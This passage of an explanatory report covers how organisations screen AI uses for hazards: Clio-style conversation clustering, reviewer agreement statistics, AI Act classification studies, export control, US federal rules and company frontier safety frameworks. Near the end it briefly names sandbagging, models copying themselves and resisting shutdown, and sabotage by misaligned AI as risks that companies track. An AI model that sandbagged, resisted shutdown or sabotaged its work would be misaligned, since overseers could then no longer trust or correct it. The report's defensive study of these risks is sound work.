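The 96 per cent is weaker evidence about novel hazards than it sounds. GPT-4 was presumably trained on much of the literature, so it may have been reproducing known uses rather than generating new ones. A use can also be missing from research papers and still be familiar to the police or to a company that sells it. Dropping "unlikely" uses removes nonsense, but it is dangerous in screening because a rare and terrible use might look unlikely too. The laboratory's managers would want to read the "unlikely" uses before discarding them.

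The researchers also showed the uses to 25 developers who work with AI, without showing them how the Act classified each one. Over half of the uses counted as high-risk or prohibited under the Act, but the developers thought most of the uses were only slightly risky for society. The study doesn't show whether the Act is too strict or the developers underestimated the dangers. It does suggest that developers who judge their own products without a list will flag fewer uses than the law restricts.

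All these results come from a model that is several generations old, so they are weak evidence of the limits of current ones. Even with better models, an organisation that asks the same model twice will get heavily overlapping answers, and capture-recapture will make the search look nearly finished. Two models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so they aren't fully independent either. A technician who works with the laboratory's instruments is a more independent source, because they know things that aren't in any model's training text.

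### Finding misuse in real conversations

A company that runs a model for customers doesn't have to imagine every use, because it can look at what people are already doing. The usual way is to check each conversation against fixed categories of misuse, such as fraud or weapons. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a way to start from the conversations instead:

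1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details.
2. Software groups the summaries that are close in meaning.
3. A language model reads examples from each group and writes a title and description.
4. It arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

The method groups conversations without needing categories written beforehand. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules. The abuse became visible only when analysts saw many accounts making nearly the same request, so a longer checklist applied to one conversation at a time would still have missed it. Anthropic also compared the groups with the output of its existing filters and found that the filters had flagged some harmless conversations and missed some harmful ones, including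 requests for translation.

In 2025 Anthropic applied a related idea to agents that operate computers. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, which helps reviewers spot misuse that isn't apparent from individual clicks.

The laboratory could do something similar with its orders. After a few months, a model could group the orders, and the managers could look at any group that doesn't fit the kinds of work they expected. They might discover that a dozen customers with different names are all ordering small steps of the same synthesis.

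This method can't replace the first screen, because there is nothing to group until people have used the system. Companies can use it to learn what the next version of the list should contain, much sooner than if they waited for newspapers to report harm. But they need access to the conversations, which they don't have when people download a model and run it on their own machines. The model that writes the summaries may also repeat a user's cover story as fact.

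### Rare catastrophes

Much of this evidence concerns fairly common faults and harms. People worry most about uses that might go wrong once, very badly, and several of the methods perform worse on rarer events.

Grouping conversations is the clearest case of a method that can miss a rare hazard. To protect privacy, Clio's published design discards groups below a minimum size, so a single person planning something terrible may never form a group large enough to keep. Even without the size limit, one conversation among a million would be easy to lose inside a larger group about ordinary chemistry.

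Drug researchers have long had this problem. Cochrane, which publishes the review of side-effect questions, warns that many adverse events are too rare or develop too slowly to appear in randomised trials. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a trial giving it to 1,000 people will include no deaths from it (0.9999^1,000). If no such deaths occur, no way of questioning the patients can reveal the risk.

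The same arithmetic applies to experiments on screening. Suppose one method catches 80 per cent of catastrophic uses and another catches 90 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 such uses per method to detect the difference reliably. If one proposed use in 1,000 is that dangerous, they would have to screen about 200,000 proposals with each method to include that many.

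The practical alternative is to plant dangerous cases. An organisation can add an invented proposal to those under review, or send the laboratory's agent a disguised order for something it should refuse, and see whether anyone notices. This gives quick results and costs little. But the testers can plant only hazards they have thought of, so a good score is weaker evidence that the screening would catch novel ones.

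The chemical accidents give some reason for optimism, since many of them killed people and the great majority involved hazards that somebody had written down. That proportion may not hold for AI, because chemists had published on dangerous reactions for generations before 1980, whereas agents that fill strangers' orders are new. The sample also covers only 21 years, so it would probably miss a hazard that causes an accident once a century.

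The advantage of asking about outcomes seems most likely to carry over. The virus in the mousepox experiment was on no American list, but a question about defeating vaccines would have flagged the experiment. Reviewers can ask what the worst result of a use would be, and work back to how somebody could cause it, without having seen that particular catastrophe before. Among the experiments here, those on usage-based reading, which starts with what matters most to users, come closest to testing this. Its success with critical faults in software documents is encouraging, but such faults are far more ordinary than a catastrophe. For the laboratory, asking about outcomes means starting with "What is the most dangerous thing a customer could get this agent to make?" and leaving late deliveries until afterwards.

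## How far reviewers agree

Two reviewers can ask the same question about the laboratory's agent and still reach different decisions. One thinks of a customer ordering a poison and flags the agent, while the other thinks only of misread orders and lets it through. An organisation that employs both will treat similar projects differently, depending on who reads the form.

Disagreement also limits how accurate a method can be. When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no decision that has a right answer, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40 cases in 100, they make at least 40 mistakes in 200 decisions, so their average accuracy is at most 80 per cent.

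### Correcting for chance

Reviewers will agree on many cases by luck, especially when they rarely flag anything. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 uses and reach the same decision on 90. If they had picked their 10 at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, passing 81 together and flagging 1 together. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two reviewers agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative kappa is worse than chance. The reviewers agreed on 90 per cent of cases, but they both flagged only 5 of the 15 uses that at least one of them flagged.

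Researchers use several measures related to kappa. *Weighted kappa* treats a small disagreement, such as "high" against "very high", as less serious than a large one. *Fleiss' kappa* and *Krippendorff's alpha* work for more than two reviewers. By a common convention, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" agreement, 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

These measures can be very low even when people nearly always give the same answer. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to check 15 facts that software had extracted about two AI systems. The experts accepted the fact in 62 of 72 answers, but alpha was −0.03, which means their few objections coincided no more often than chance would predict. In screening, most uses are harmless and the few flags are what matter, so a low kappa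 is worth taking seriously even when raw agreement is high.

### Experts judging research outside the lists

The closest study to screening with open questions comes from biology. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, recruited 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 synthetic biology students. Each person assessed up to four real projects from past iGEM competitions:

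- using insects to spread viruses that protect crops from bacteria
- engineering cells to build proteins from amino acids outside the standard set
- helping a fungus that kills cockroaches to evade their immune systems
- engineering bacteria to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen, for medical research

None of the projects involved an agent or effect named on the official American lists, so reviewers had to judge the risk for themselves. They read four to eight pages about a project, then worked through questions from a government guide about who might misuse the results, how easily, and with what consequences. Finally, they rated the risk from 1 to 5 and said which of eight safeguards they would recommend, ranging from more training to stopping the project.

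The experts disagreed widely. On two of the projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible scores. Three of the four projects had average ratings too close to tell apart statistically, so a project's score depended heavily on who gave it. The experts' estimates of the share of all synthetic biology research that could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 per cent.

Two experts chosen at random agreed on about 60 per cent of the safeguards. They agreed 81 per cent of the time on whether to change or stop a project, mainly because few experts recommended either. On the other six safeguards they agreed 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 50 per cent expected if they had answered yes or no at random.

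Greene and colleagues don't report a kappa, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight safeguards, or 30 per cent. Two people who each recommended 30 per cent at random would both say yes 9 per cent of the time (0.30 × 0.30) and both say no 49 per cent of the time (0.70 × 0.70), so they would agree about 58 per cent of the time. With observed agreement of 0.60, kappa is then about (0.60 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.05. This estimate treats all the safeguards as equally popular. Correcting for their actual differences in popularity would raise the expected agreement and lower kappa further.

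Experienced reviewers didn't seem to agree with each other any more than inexperienced ones. The experts' ratings varied as much as the students', although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small. The experts rated the projects as less risky on average (2.32 against 2.93) and recommended fewer safeguards. The largest gap was over psilocybin, which the experts rated 1.80 and the students 3.50. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have differed over whether making illegal drugs counts as the kind of misuse they were supposed to consider.

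The guided questions did not change the students' average rating, which the researchers measured before and after the questions. That is discouraging, since the questions are meant to make people think of things they had missed. But some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered them, and students who had just written down a number may have been reluctant to change it. The experts gave only one rating, so nobody knows whether the questions changed their minds.

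Real reviewers would probably agree more than this. The researchers chose projects that had already raised concern, and the competition's rules exclude work with the most dangerous pathogens, so there were no obviously safe or obviously dangerous cases to agree on. The study's reviewers also couldn't ask the project teams anything, and several complained that they had too little information. However, the researchers reduced the four possible answers about each safeguard to yes or no, which may have hidden some disagreement.

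### What a panel of five might leave out

Institutions usually review dual-use research in panels, and American policy required at least five members. Greene and colleagues used their results to estimate what such a panel might lack. Two of the eight experts who assessed the insect project would have stopped it. If a quarter of all experts think so, the chance that a random panel of five includes none of them is

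(1 − 0.25)⁵ ≈ 0.24

For the psilocybin project, which one expert in eight would have stopped, the chance is 51 per cent. Nobody knows whether stopping either project would have been right, but a panel should at least hear the argument for stopping. If nobody makes it at the start, discussion is unlikely to produce it, because groups that already agree tend to become more certain as they talk.

By the same arithmetic, if two institutions each reviewed the insect project, there is a 36 per cent chance (2 × 0.24 × 0.76) that one panel would include somebody who wanted to stop it and the other would not. A panel would need 11 members to bring the chance of having no such person below 5 per cent.

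These numbers are very uncertain because they are based on eight people. Two out of eight is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent, so the 24 per cent figure could be anywhere from under 1 to about 85 per cent. Even so, a small panel can easily leave out a common minority view by chance.

### Whole committees and the same project

Greene and colleagues expect groups to vary less than individuals, since members can pool what they know. Institutional biosafety committees are the obvious place to check this, but there appears to be no published study that gave several of them the same protocol and compared their decisions. Reviews that could be compared already exist, because a project with engineered genetic material that runs at several institutions generally needs a separate review at each (Caruso, Myatt and Bierer, 2020, *Innovation in biosafety oversight*).

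Research ethics committees, which protect the people who take part in studies, are the nearest substitute. England has 67 of them for health and social care research, each with up to 18 members, and the authority that runs them sometimes sends the same real project to many committees. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes from two of these exercises, and also analysed a third in which researchers took their own trial to 12 committees without saying that it was a test.

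| Project | Committees | Verdicts | Chance that two committees agree | Average share of a committee's concerns that were common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 23% |
| Sleep boxes for babies who share a bed with their parents | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 35% |
| Feeding premature babies during blood transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable, after replies | 59% | 32% |

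The fourth column follows from the verdicts. In the last column, a concern is common if at least half the committees raised it. A "provisional" verdict means the committee wants changes or answers before it decides. So groups disagree too, even when an application has only two likely outcomes.

The committees disagreed even more about their reasons. They raised 130 different concerns about the herbal medicine trial, and only eight came up in more than half the committees. All the committees had the same template with ten areas to consider, such as consent and the balance of risks and benefits, but this evidently didn't lead them to the same concerns. It was often unclear from the minutes why one committee rejected the trial when another asked for changes.

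Part of the disagreement in the third exercise was about values. The researchers wanted to enrol babies automatically unless their parents opted out, and all three committees that rejected the trial thought this was unethical. More information would not have changed their minds. Other objections were easier to settle. Ten committees asked for written replies, and eight approved the trial after reading them. In the first two exercises, committees couldn't question the researchers, which may have made those verdicts harsher or more varied than usual.

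Reviewers also disagree when the law sets a written threshold. American ethics boards must decide whether a study poses more than "minimal risk", because some studies that don't can go ahead without individual consent. In *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk*, people with experience of these boards disagreed about the risk of research that only reuses existing records. One said that a conservative institution might see more than minimal risk in a database of sensitive, identifiable information, while another institution would not. Several were surprised by how much their colleagues' answers varied.

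### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a similar test on industrial hazards, the ASSURANCE project. Seven teams from six European countries analysed the same ammonia storage plant, which had one refrigerated tank that could hold 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, could join the same site visit, and worked from the same set of answers and assumptions.

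The teams still produced very different estimates of how often accidents would happen and how bad they would be. *Probabilistic* teams considered how likely each accident was, while *deterministic* teams concentrated on what would happen if it occurred. The teams' rankings of the hazards depended on which approach they took, and could be completely different.

The probabilistic teams ranked the hazards in much the same order, even though their frequency estimates differed widely. This suggests that an organisation may get more consistent answers by asking reviewers which hazards are worst than by asking for a probability. The organisation also needs to tell reviewers whether a rare disaster should rank above a common nuisance, or they will each decide for themselves.

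Analysts may not realise how much they would disagree with others. Lauridsen and colleagues mention an earlier European exercise in which each team stated its margin of error. Those margins were much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

Some teams in ASSURANCE used HAZOP, but others used different methods, and most combined several. The study therefore can't show how far seven teams would agree if they all applied the same HAZOP guide words to the same pipes.

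### Matching uses to the AI Act

Lists are supposed to make agreement easier, but the evidence from the EU AI Act suggests that they help mostly with easy cases.

The earliest large attempt used the drafts of the Act. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, tried to classify 106 business uses of AI. It put 19 in the high-risk class and 44 in the low-risk class, thought one might be prohibited, and could not decide about the other 42, or 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 per cent. These figures are out of date because legislators have since changed the wording, but one of the phrases that caused trouble was "safety component", which legislators had to redefine in 2026.

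An unclear case indicates where disagreement is likely, but it isn't itself a disagreement, since only one organisation did the sorting. appliedAI expected companies to treat doubtful systems as high-risk to be safe, while its discussions with European institutions suggested that most of these systems would be low-risk.

Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, a master's thesis, measured agreement directly. Seven legal experts and nine others, mostly with technical backgrounds, classified eight uses under a draft of the Act. Four of the uses were meant to be obvious and four were not. Participants worked either from the Act's text alone or with a decision tree, which led them to an answer through at most 20 yes/no questions. The figures are Krippendorff's alpha:

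| Uses | Participants | Text alone | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | All | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Obvious | Legal experts | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Obvious | Others | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Not obvious | All | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Not obvious | Legal experts | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Not obvious | Others | 0.16 | −0.03 |

The decision tree helped people without legal training agree on the obvious uses but made them agree less on the others. One of the others was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment. Most people called it high-risk when they had only the text, but with the tree they split between prohibited and limited risk, the classes on either side. The tree began by asking whether a system could significantly harm fundamental rights. People who said yes went on to the prohibitions and often stopped there, while those who said no skipped the high-risk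 questions. A vague question reduces agreement more at the top of a tree than in a questionnaire, because a different answer changes which questions people answer next.

Each alpha is very uncertain because there were so few people and uses. Even so, agreement on the less obvious uses was poor with either method. It was not clearly better than agreement among the biologists who judged unlisted projects, though the tasks are too different to compare closely.

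In a more recent test, which used the current Act, the five experts who checked facts for Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues also classified the two systems. One program ranks job applicants, a use that Annex III lists as high-risk almost word for word, and all five experts called it high-risk. The other marks organs on medical scans and predicts facts about the patient's body. Three experts called it high-risk, one called it prohibited, and one couldn't tell. The researchers had picked it because its class was open to dispute. The experts' workbook contained requirements that apply only to high-risk systems, which may have influenced some of them to choose that class.

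*Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), a study by researchers at Siemens, helps explain why people make mistakes. The researchers gave a web-based decision tree to 78 employees of a large industrial company, observing 11 closely and letting the other 67 work alone. Some of the 11 misread the questions about prohibited practices. They thought about how somebody might misuse a system, but the questions were about its intended purpose. Of the 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of these named the question about whether EU product law requires a third-party assessment, which many lawyers would also find hard. Each person classified a different system, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed.

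Agreement can be much higher when the task is narrow and people train for it. In Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by whether they mainly dealt with a risk specific to AI, a management process or a document, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. Agreement was highest for documents (0.73) and lowest for AI risks (0.61), which took more judgement to recognise. But sorting sentences of law is easier than deciding how dangerous a system is, and the raters had practised on 21 of the same requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough.

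### Language models as reviewers

A language model can classify thousands of uses from the same instructions, so it might seem to solve the problem. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had one model write 339 short descriptions of AI systems, each designed to fit a particular risk level. A second model, with access to relevant parts of the Act, then classified them. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms:

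| Risk level | Share recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 89% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 88% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 88% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 29% | 0.45 |

The model's most common mistake was confusing the two lowest levels. This is the least harmful kind for a screen, because neither level is high-risk. The model also failed to recognise about one in nine of the prohibited and high-risk systems, which is more serious.

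The scores are also better evidence of agreement than of accuracy, because a model supplied the answers that were counted as correct. The model wrote each description to fit a level, so the descriptions probably contained clearer clues than a vendor's brochure would. In a few cases, the researchers thought the intended level was debatable.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared models with human experts in scoring how well AI systems complied with the Act. The weakest general-purpose model tested reached a weighted kappa of 0.62 with the experts. Some models were more lenient than the experts, which would mean more misses in a screen. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so current ones may do better. Scoring compliance is also a different task from deciding which systems need a closer look.

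### When everybody makes the same mistake

Reviewers can agree completely and still be wrong. If ten careful lawyers looked up the laboratory's agent in Annex III, probably all ten would correctly report no match and so miss the danger. A screen that flags everything also produces complete agreement, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems to examine.

With Hanif's decision tree, reviewers agreed more on the four obvious uses, and correct answers rose from 21 to 23 out of 32. But they did worse on the only one of those uses that Hanif counted as high-risk, a system that reads patients' emotions. Four of eight answers about it were right without the tree, and three with it. Some people decided that the system wouldn't seriously harm anyone's rights, and that answer took them past the high-risk class in the tree.

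People with similar training may also share blind spots. The four raters who sorted the Act's requirements all worked at the same institution and had backgrounds in AI. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues say the raters' agreement shows consistency but doesn't show that they read the law correctly.

Agreement among specialists can be hard to check against events. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, has experts rank the main risks of applications built on language models. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking with one based on recorded incidents. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the match may have been no better than chance. The experts ranked prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, while in the incident-based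 ranking they came twelfth and second.

The experts could still be right. Anyone can notice a chatbot spreading false claims, but a company may never discover a hidden instruction that made its software leak data, or may keep quiet about it. The experts may also have been ranking what could happen next. But a company that relied only on their agreement couldn't tell whether they had anticipated a real danger or all made the same mistake.

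### What raises agreement

Nobody seems to have tested the usual remedies by giving them to some screening reviewers and not to others. Most of the proposals below come from Greene and colleagues, who based them on their own results and on older research into group decisions.

An organisation could have its reviewers practise on a dozen past proposals, as the four raters of the Act's requirements did on their sample. People at the industrial company opened examples and definitions more often than any other help, while links to the legal text were the least useful. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner recommend an official catalogue of classified systems that gives the reasoning for each step. Without the reasoning, a reviewer who sees that a restaurant chatbot passed can't tell whether it passed because it was a chatbot or because a wrong booking is easy to fix.

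**Stated harm mechanisms.** Greene and colleagues want reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how, as well as give a score. Two reviewers might both rate the laboratory's agent 3 out of 5, one because it could mix the wrong chemicals and the other because a customer could order a poison. They appear to agree, but they would want different safeguards. If they instead gave it 2 and 5, their notes would show whether one of them had missed the customer or thought such a customer unlikely. Mentioning the customer may be enough to correct an oversight, but a disagreement about likelihood may require information about who places orders.

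Committee members should rate each case privately, then each share their full view before anyone debates it. Otherwise a group tends to settle on the first idea it hears, or on the view of its most confident or senior member. This can make the committee look less united at first, because members reveal differences they would have kept to themselves. The ratings also give the organisation a record of how far its reviewers disagree, which it can use to calculate kappa after a few dozen cases.

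**Precedents.** Committees often can't follow their earlier decisions because they don't know the reasons for them. *Managing What You Can’t Measure* explains that American rules require ethics boards to give reasons in their minutes only for controversial decisions, and that many boards record little more than that. The members who review a change to a study may not be those who approved it. The paper proposes software that shows them the earlier reasons. Greene and colleagues would go further and turn repeated decisions into rules. For instance, reviewers recommended better security for the psilocybin project more than 80 per cent of the time, so future projects with psychoactive drugs could have it by default. Such rules could make committees repeat a bad early decision, so somebody has to be able to overturn it.

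None of these will settle a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. The American nuclear regulator sets a limit so cautious that nearly everyone should accept it, and then requires whatever precautions are necessary to stay below it. Greene and colleagues think a common limit would help with biological research too, but they admit that the risk is much harder to calculate when it depends on what malicious people decide to do. The risk from an AI agent that takes orders from strangers is hard to calculate for the same reason.

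Several institutions can also accept the review of a single committee, as in the biosafety agreement that Caruso and colleagues describe. This saves time and guarantees one answer, but it doesn't make that answer more likely to be right, and it removes a second review that might have caught an error.

Reviewers can sometimes agree on a safeguard without agreeing about the risk. If a safeguard adds little burden, people who think a hazard unlikely can accept it as easily as people who think it serious. The laboratory's managers might disagree about whether anyone would use their agent to make a poison, but they could still accept a cap on quantities and a check on new customers' identities. They would have to settle the disagreement before requiring a person to read every order, because that would remove much of the reason for buying the agent.

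## Combining a list with open questions, up to the most capable models

An organisation can screen each use with both a list and open questions, and flag the use if either method flags it.

Suppose an organisation screens 1,000 proposed uses, of which 10 are dangerous. Its list catches 60 per cent of the dangerous uses and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones. Its open questions catch 70 per cent and wrongly flag 15 per cent. These are invented figures, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the results are:

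dangerous uses caught = 1 − (0.40 × 0.30) = 88 per cent

harmless uses flagged = 1 − (0.98 × 0.85) = 16.7 per cent

That is 8.8 of the 10 dangerous uses, on average, and 165 of the 990 harmless ones.

The mistakes may well not be independent, because the people who answer the questions may overlook the same dangers as the people who wrote the list. In the worst case, the list catches nothing that the questions miss, and the two together catch only 7 of the 10 dangerous uses. In the best case, they catch all 10.

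| Rule for flagging | Dangerous uses caught | False alarms | Flags per dangerous use caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 6 | 20 | 4 |
| Questions alone | 7 | 149 | 22 |
| Either one, with independent mistakes | 8.8 | 165 | 20 |
| Either one, in the worst case | 7 | 165 | 25 |
| Only if both do, with independent mistakes | 4.2 | 3 | 2 |

An organisation that already has the list and adds the questions gets about 145 more false alarms. If the two methods make mistakes independently, it also catches 2.8 more dangerous uses, which is 52 false alarms for each extra catch. In the worst case, it catches only one more for the same 145 false alarms. Adding the list to the questions produces far fewer false alarms for each extra catch, about 9 if the mistakes are independent.

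Flagging a use only when both methods flag it produces hardly any false alarms, but misses more than half of the dangerous uses. That might be acceptable for deciding whether to ban something, but it works poorly for screening.

The organisation can also save time by responding differently to the two kinds of flag. If every flag led to a four-hour review, the 174 flags from the combined screen would take almost 700 hours. If only matches with the list led to the full review, and worrying answers led to a half-hour conversation, the total would be under 180 hours. This works only if the people holding those conversations recognise the dangerous cases and send them on.

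### Export control: a duty that starts with knowledge

The European Union's export rules combine a list with a catch-all. The list is in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616* reproduces. The list names *dual-use items*, which are goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A company needs a licence to export any of them from the EU.

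Article 4 extends this to unlisted dual-use items intended for certain purposes. The main ones are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the missiles that carry them, and military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The exporter's duty depends on what it knows:

- If the authorities tell the exporter that an item is or may be meant for such a purpose, it needs a licence.
- If the exporter is itself aware of such a purpose, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence.
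- If the exporter merely has grounds for suspicion, it needs a licence only where national law requires one.

Export control avoids most of the unfairness that a catch-all in the AI Act's list would create, because the exporting company has either been warned or already knows.

The drawback is that an exporter who never asks what customers want won't be aware of much. Article 5, which covers surveillance technology, refers to what exporters learn from their own *due diligence*, or background checks, but Article 4 doesn't mention such checks.

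Suppose the contract laboratory is in the EU, and its agent emails a customer abroad some technical results that would help someone make a chemical weapon. Sending technology electronically counts as an export. The customer may have stated the purpose plainly in the order, but only the agent read it. Article 4 doesn't settle whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has read.

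### American agencies: a definition and a list

In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), White House budget director Vought (2025) gave federal agencies both a general definition of *high-impact AI* and a list of cases presumed to meet it. AI meets the definition if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as civil rights, access to jobs and credit, health and safety, or critical infrastructure.

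The list has 15 categories. Officials can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, but they must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule them. A use that isn't on the list still counts as high-impact if it meets the definition.

An agency must test a high-impact system before using it, have someone outside the project review an impact assessment, monitor the results and, where appropriate, let people appeal. Otherwise it must stop using the system. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must recertify the waiver every year.

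One category covers the "transport, safety, design, development, or use of hazardous chemicals or biological agents". This category would probably flag the laboratory's agent if a federal agency ran it. The AI Act's list has nothing similar. But M-25-21 excludes most AI that agencies use to carry out research, so an agency that described the laboratory's work as research might avoid the requirements.

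Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses among the more than 3,600 that 41 agencies reported for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counted another 110 that fell into a listed category but that agencies had decided were not high-impact. Agencies therefore set aside the presumption that a listed use is high-impact for at least about a fifth of the listed uses they reported (110 out of at most 555).

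Many agencies did so by saying that the AI wasn't a "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the data for Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. Most such systems advise a person, and it is hard to tell how much the person relied on the advice. Friedler thinks it would be much easier to decide whether the AI was part of the process at all.

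Agencies also flagged very different shares of their uses. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* shows that the Department of Veterans Affairs labelled 215 of its 367 uses high-impact, while the Department of Health and Human Services labelled 2 of 447. The departments do different work, and Veterans Affairs runs hospitals. But Health and Human Services reported 89 health and medical uses, so it is surprising that it found only two high-impact uses of any kind.

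Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those flagged as risky under the previous administration's rules, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, including some that sort threats at FBI field offices. Another eight gained the label. These counts don't separate uses that matched a category from uses that met only the definition, so they can't show whether any uses missing from the list were identified using the definition.

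Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements or switch the systems off. Around that time, several edited their inventories, and some removed high-impact labels. They may have looked at the systems more carefully as the deadline approached, or been avoiding the requirements.

Agencies also decide in different ways. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* reports that the Department of Energy wrote a checklist, while the Department of Transportation has a review committee and a system that tracks each decision. No agency with a public plan said it had granted a waiver.

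It is hard to tell what a flag achieves in practice. Agencies left the entries on testing and independent review blank for about 71 per cent of high-impact uses. AI Analytics warns that a blank doesn't mean an agency skipped the work. Only 16 of the 445 uses had an established way to appeal.

### The European code for the most capable models

The company that develops a general-purpose model can't list everything its customers will do with it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, therefore starts from the harm a model could make possible. Companies can follow the chapter to meet their duties under the AI Act for the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with *systemic risk*. The drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

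A company that signs the Code has to identify its model's risks in these steps:

1. Compile a list of possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The company draws on research, incidents, near misses and information from regulators.
2. Study the nature and possible sources of each risk. An appendix has 37 sources, such as a model's ability to control physical systems or its tendency to collude with other models.
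3. Decide which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.
4. Add four risks regardless of the answers so far. They are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.
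5. Write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

Every company must consider at least the four named risks. The headings in the first step are broad enough to cover almost any serious harm. The examples under them include concentration of power and non-consensual intimate images (later the subject of the Act's ninth prohibition). But a company can list an unusual risk in the first step and dismiss it in the third by arguing that it isn't specific to advanced models.

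The European Commission also requires "open-ended testing" to find unexpected behaviour. Companies do this while analysing risks they have already identified, so they don't have to test for a risk that the third step ruled out. A tester studying cyberattacks might still notice something else, and companies have to keep monitoring their models after release, for example by collecting users' reports or following public forums.

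For each of the four named risks, a company must define measurable levels of capability that show how serious the risk is. For any other risk, the company can use different criteria if such levels don't suit it. This prevents a company from ignoring an unusual risk just because nobody has a test for it.

The Code would require the developer of the model behind the laboratory's agent to consider chemical weapons and whether the model could operate equipment. That would cover the dangerous customer better than the AI Act's list of uses does. But the Code applies to models, not to the products that other companies build on them. The developer might not know that this laboratory fills orders without anyone reading them, so the managers would still need their own screen.

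### What the companies watch for

AI companies also have their own frameworks for deciding which dangers need special precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is concerned with severe harm, which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI makes a capability a *tracked category*, with regular tests and planned safeguards, if the risk meets five criteria:

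- *Plausible*: there is an identifiable path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests can closely follow the capability.
- *Severe*: the harm reaches the scale above.
- *Net new*: people couldn't do the same thing with tools available in 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

OpenAI puts dangers that don't meet all five in a second group, called *research categories*, and promises to study them and work on ways to measure them. They include *sandbagging*, where a model performs differently in safety tests than in real use, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

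Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and new chemical and biological weapons, as well as thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. *Misaligned* AI pursues aims its developers didn't intend, and the policy focuses mainly on sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) traces the ways a model could cause severe harm and then identifies the minimum capabilities it would need.

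| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main categories | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misaligned AI |
| Basis for choosing them | Five criteria | The catastrophic risks the company gives most priority | Paths to severe harm |
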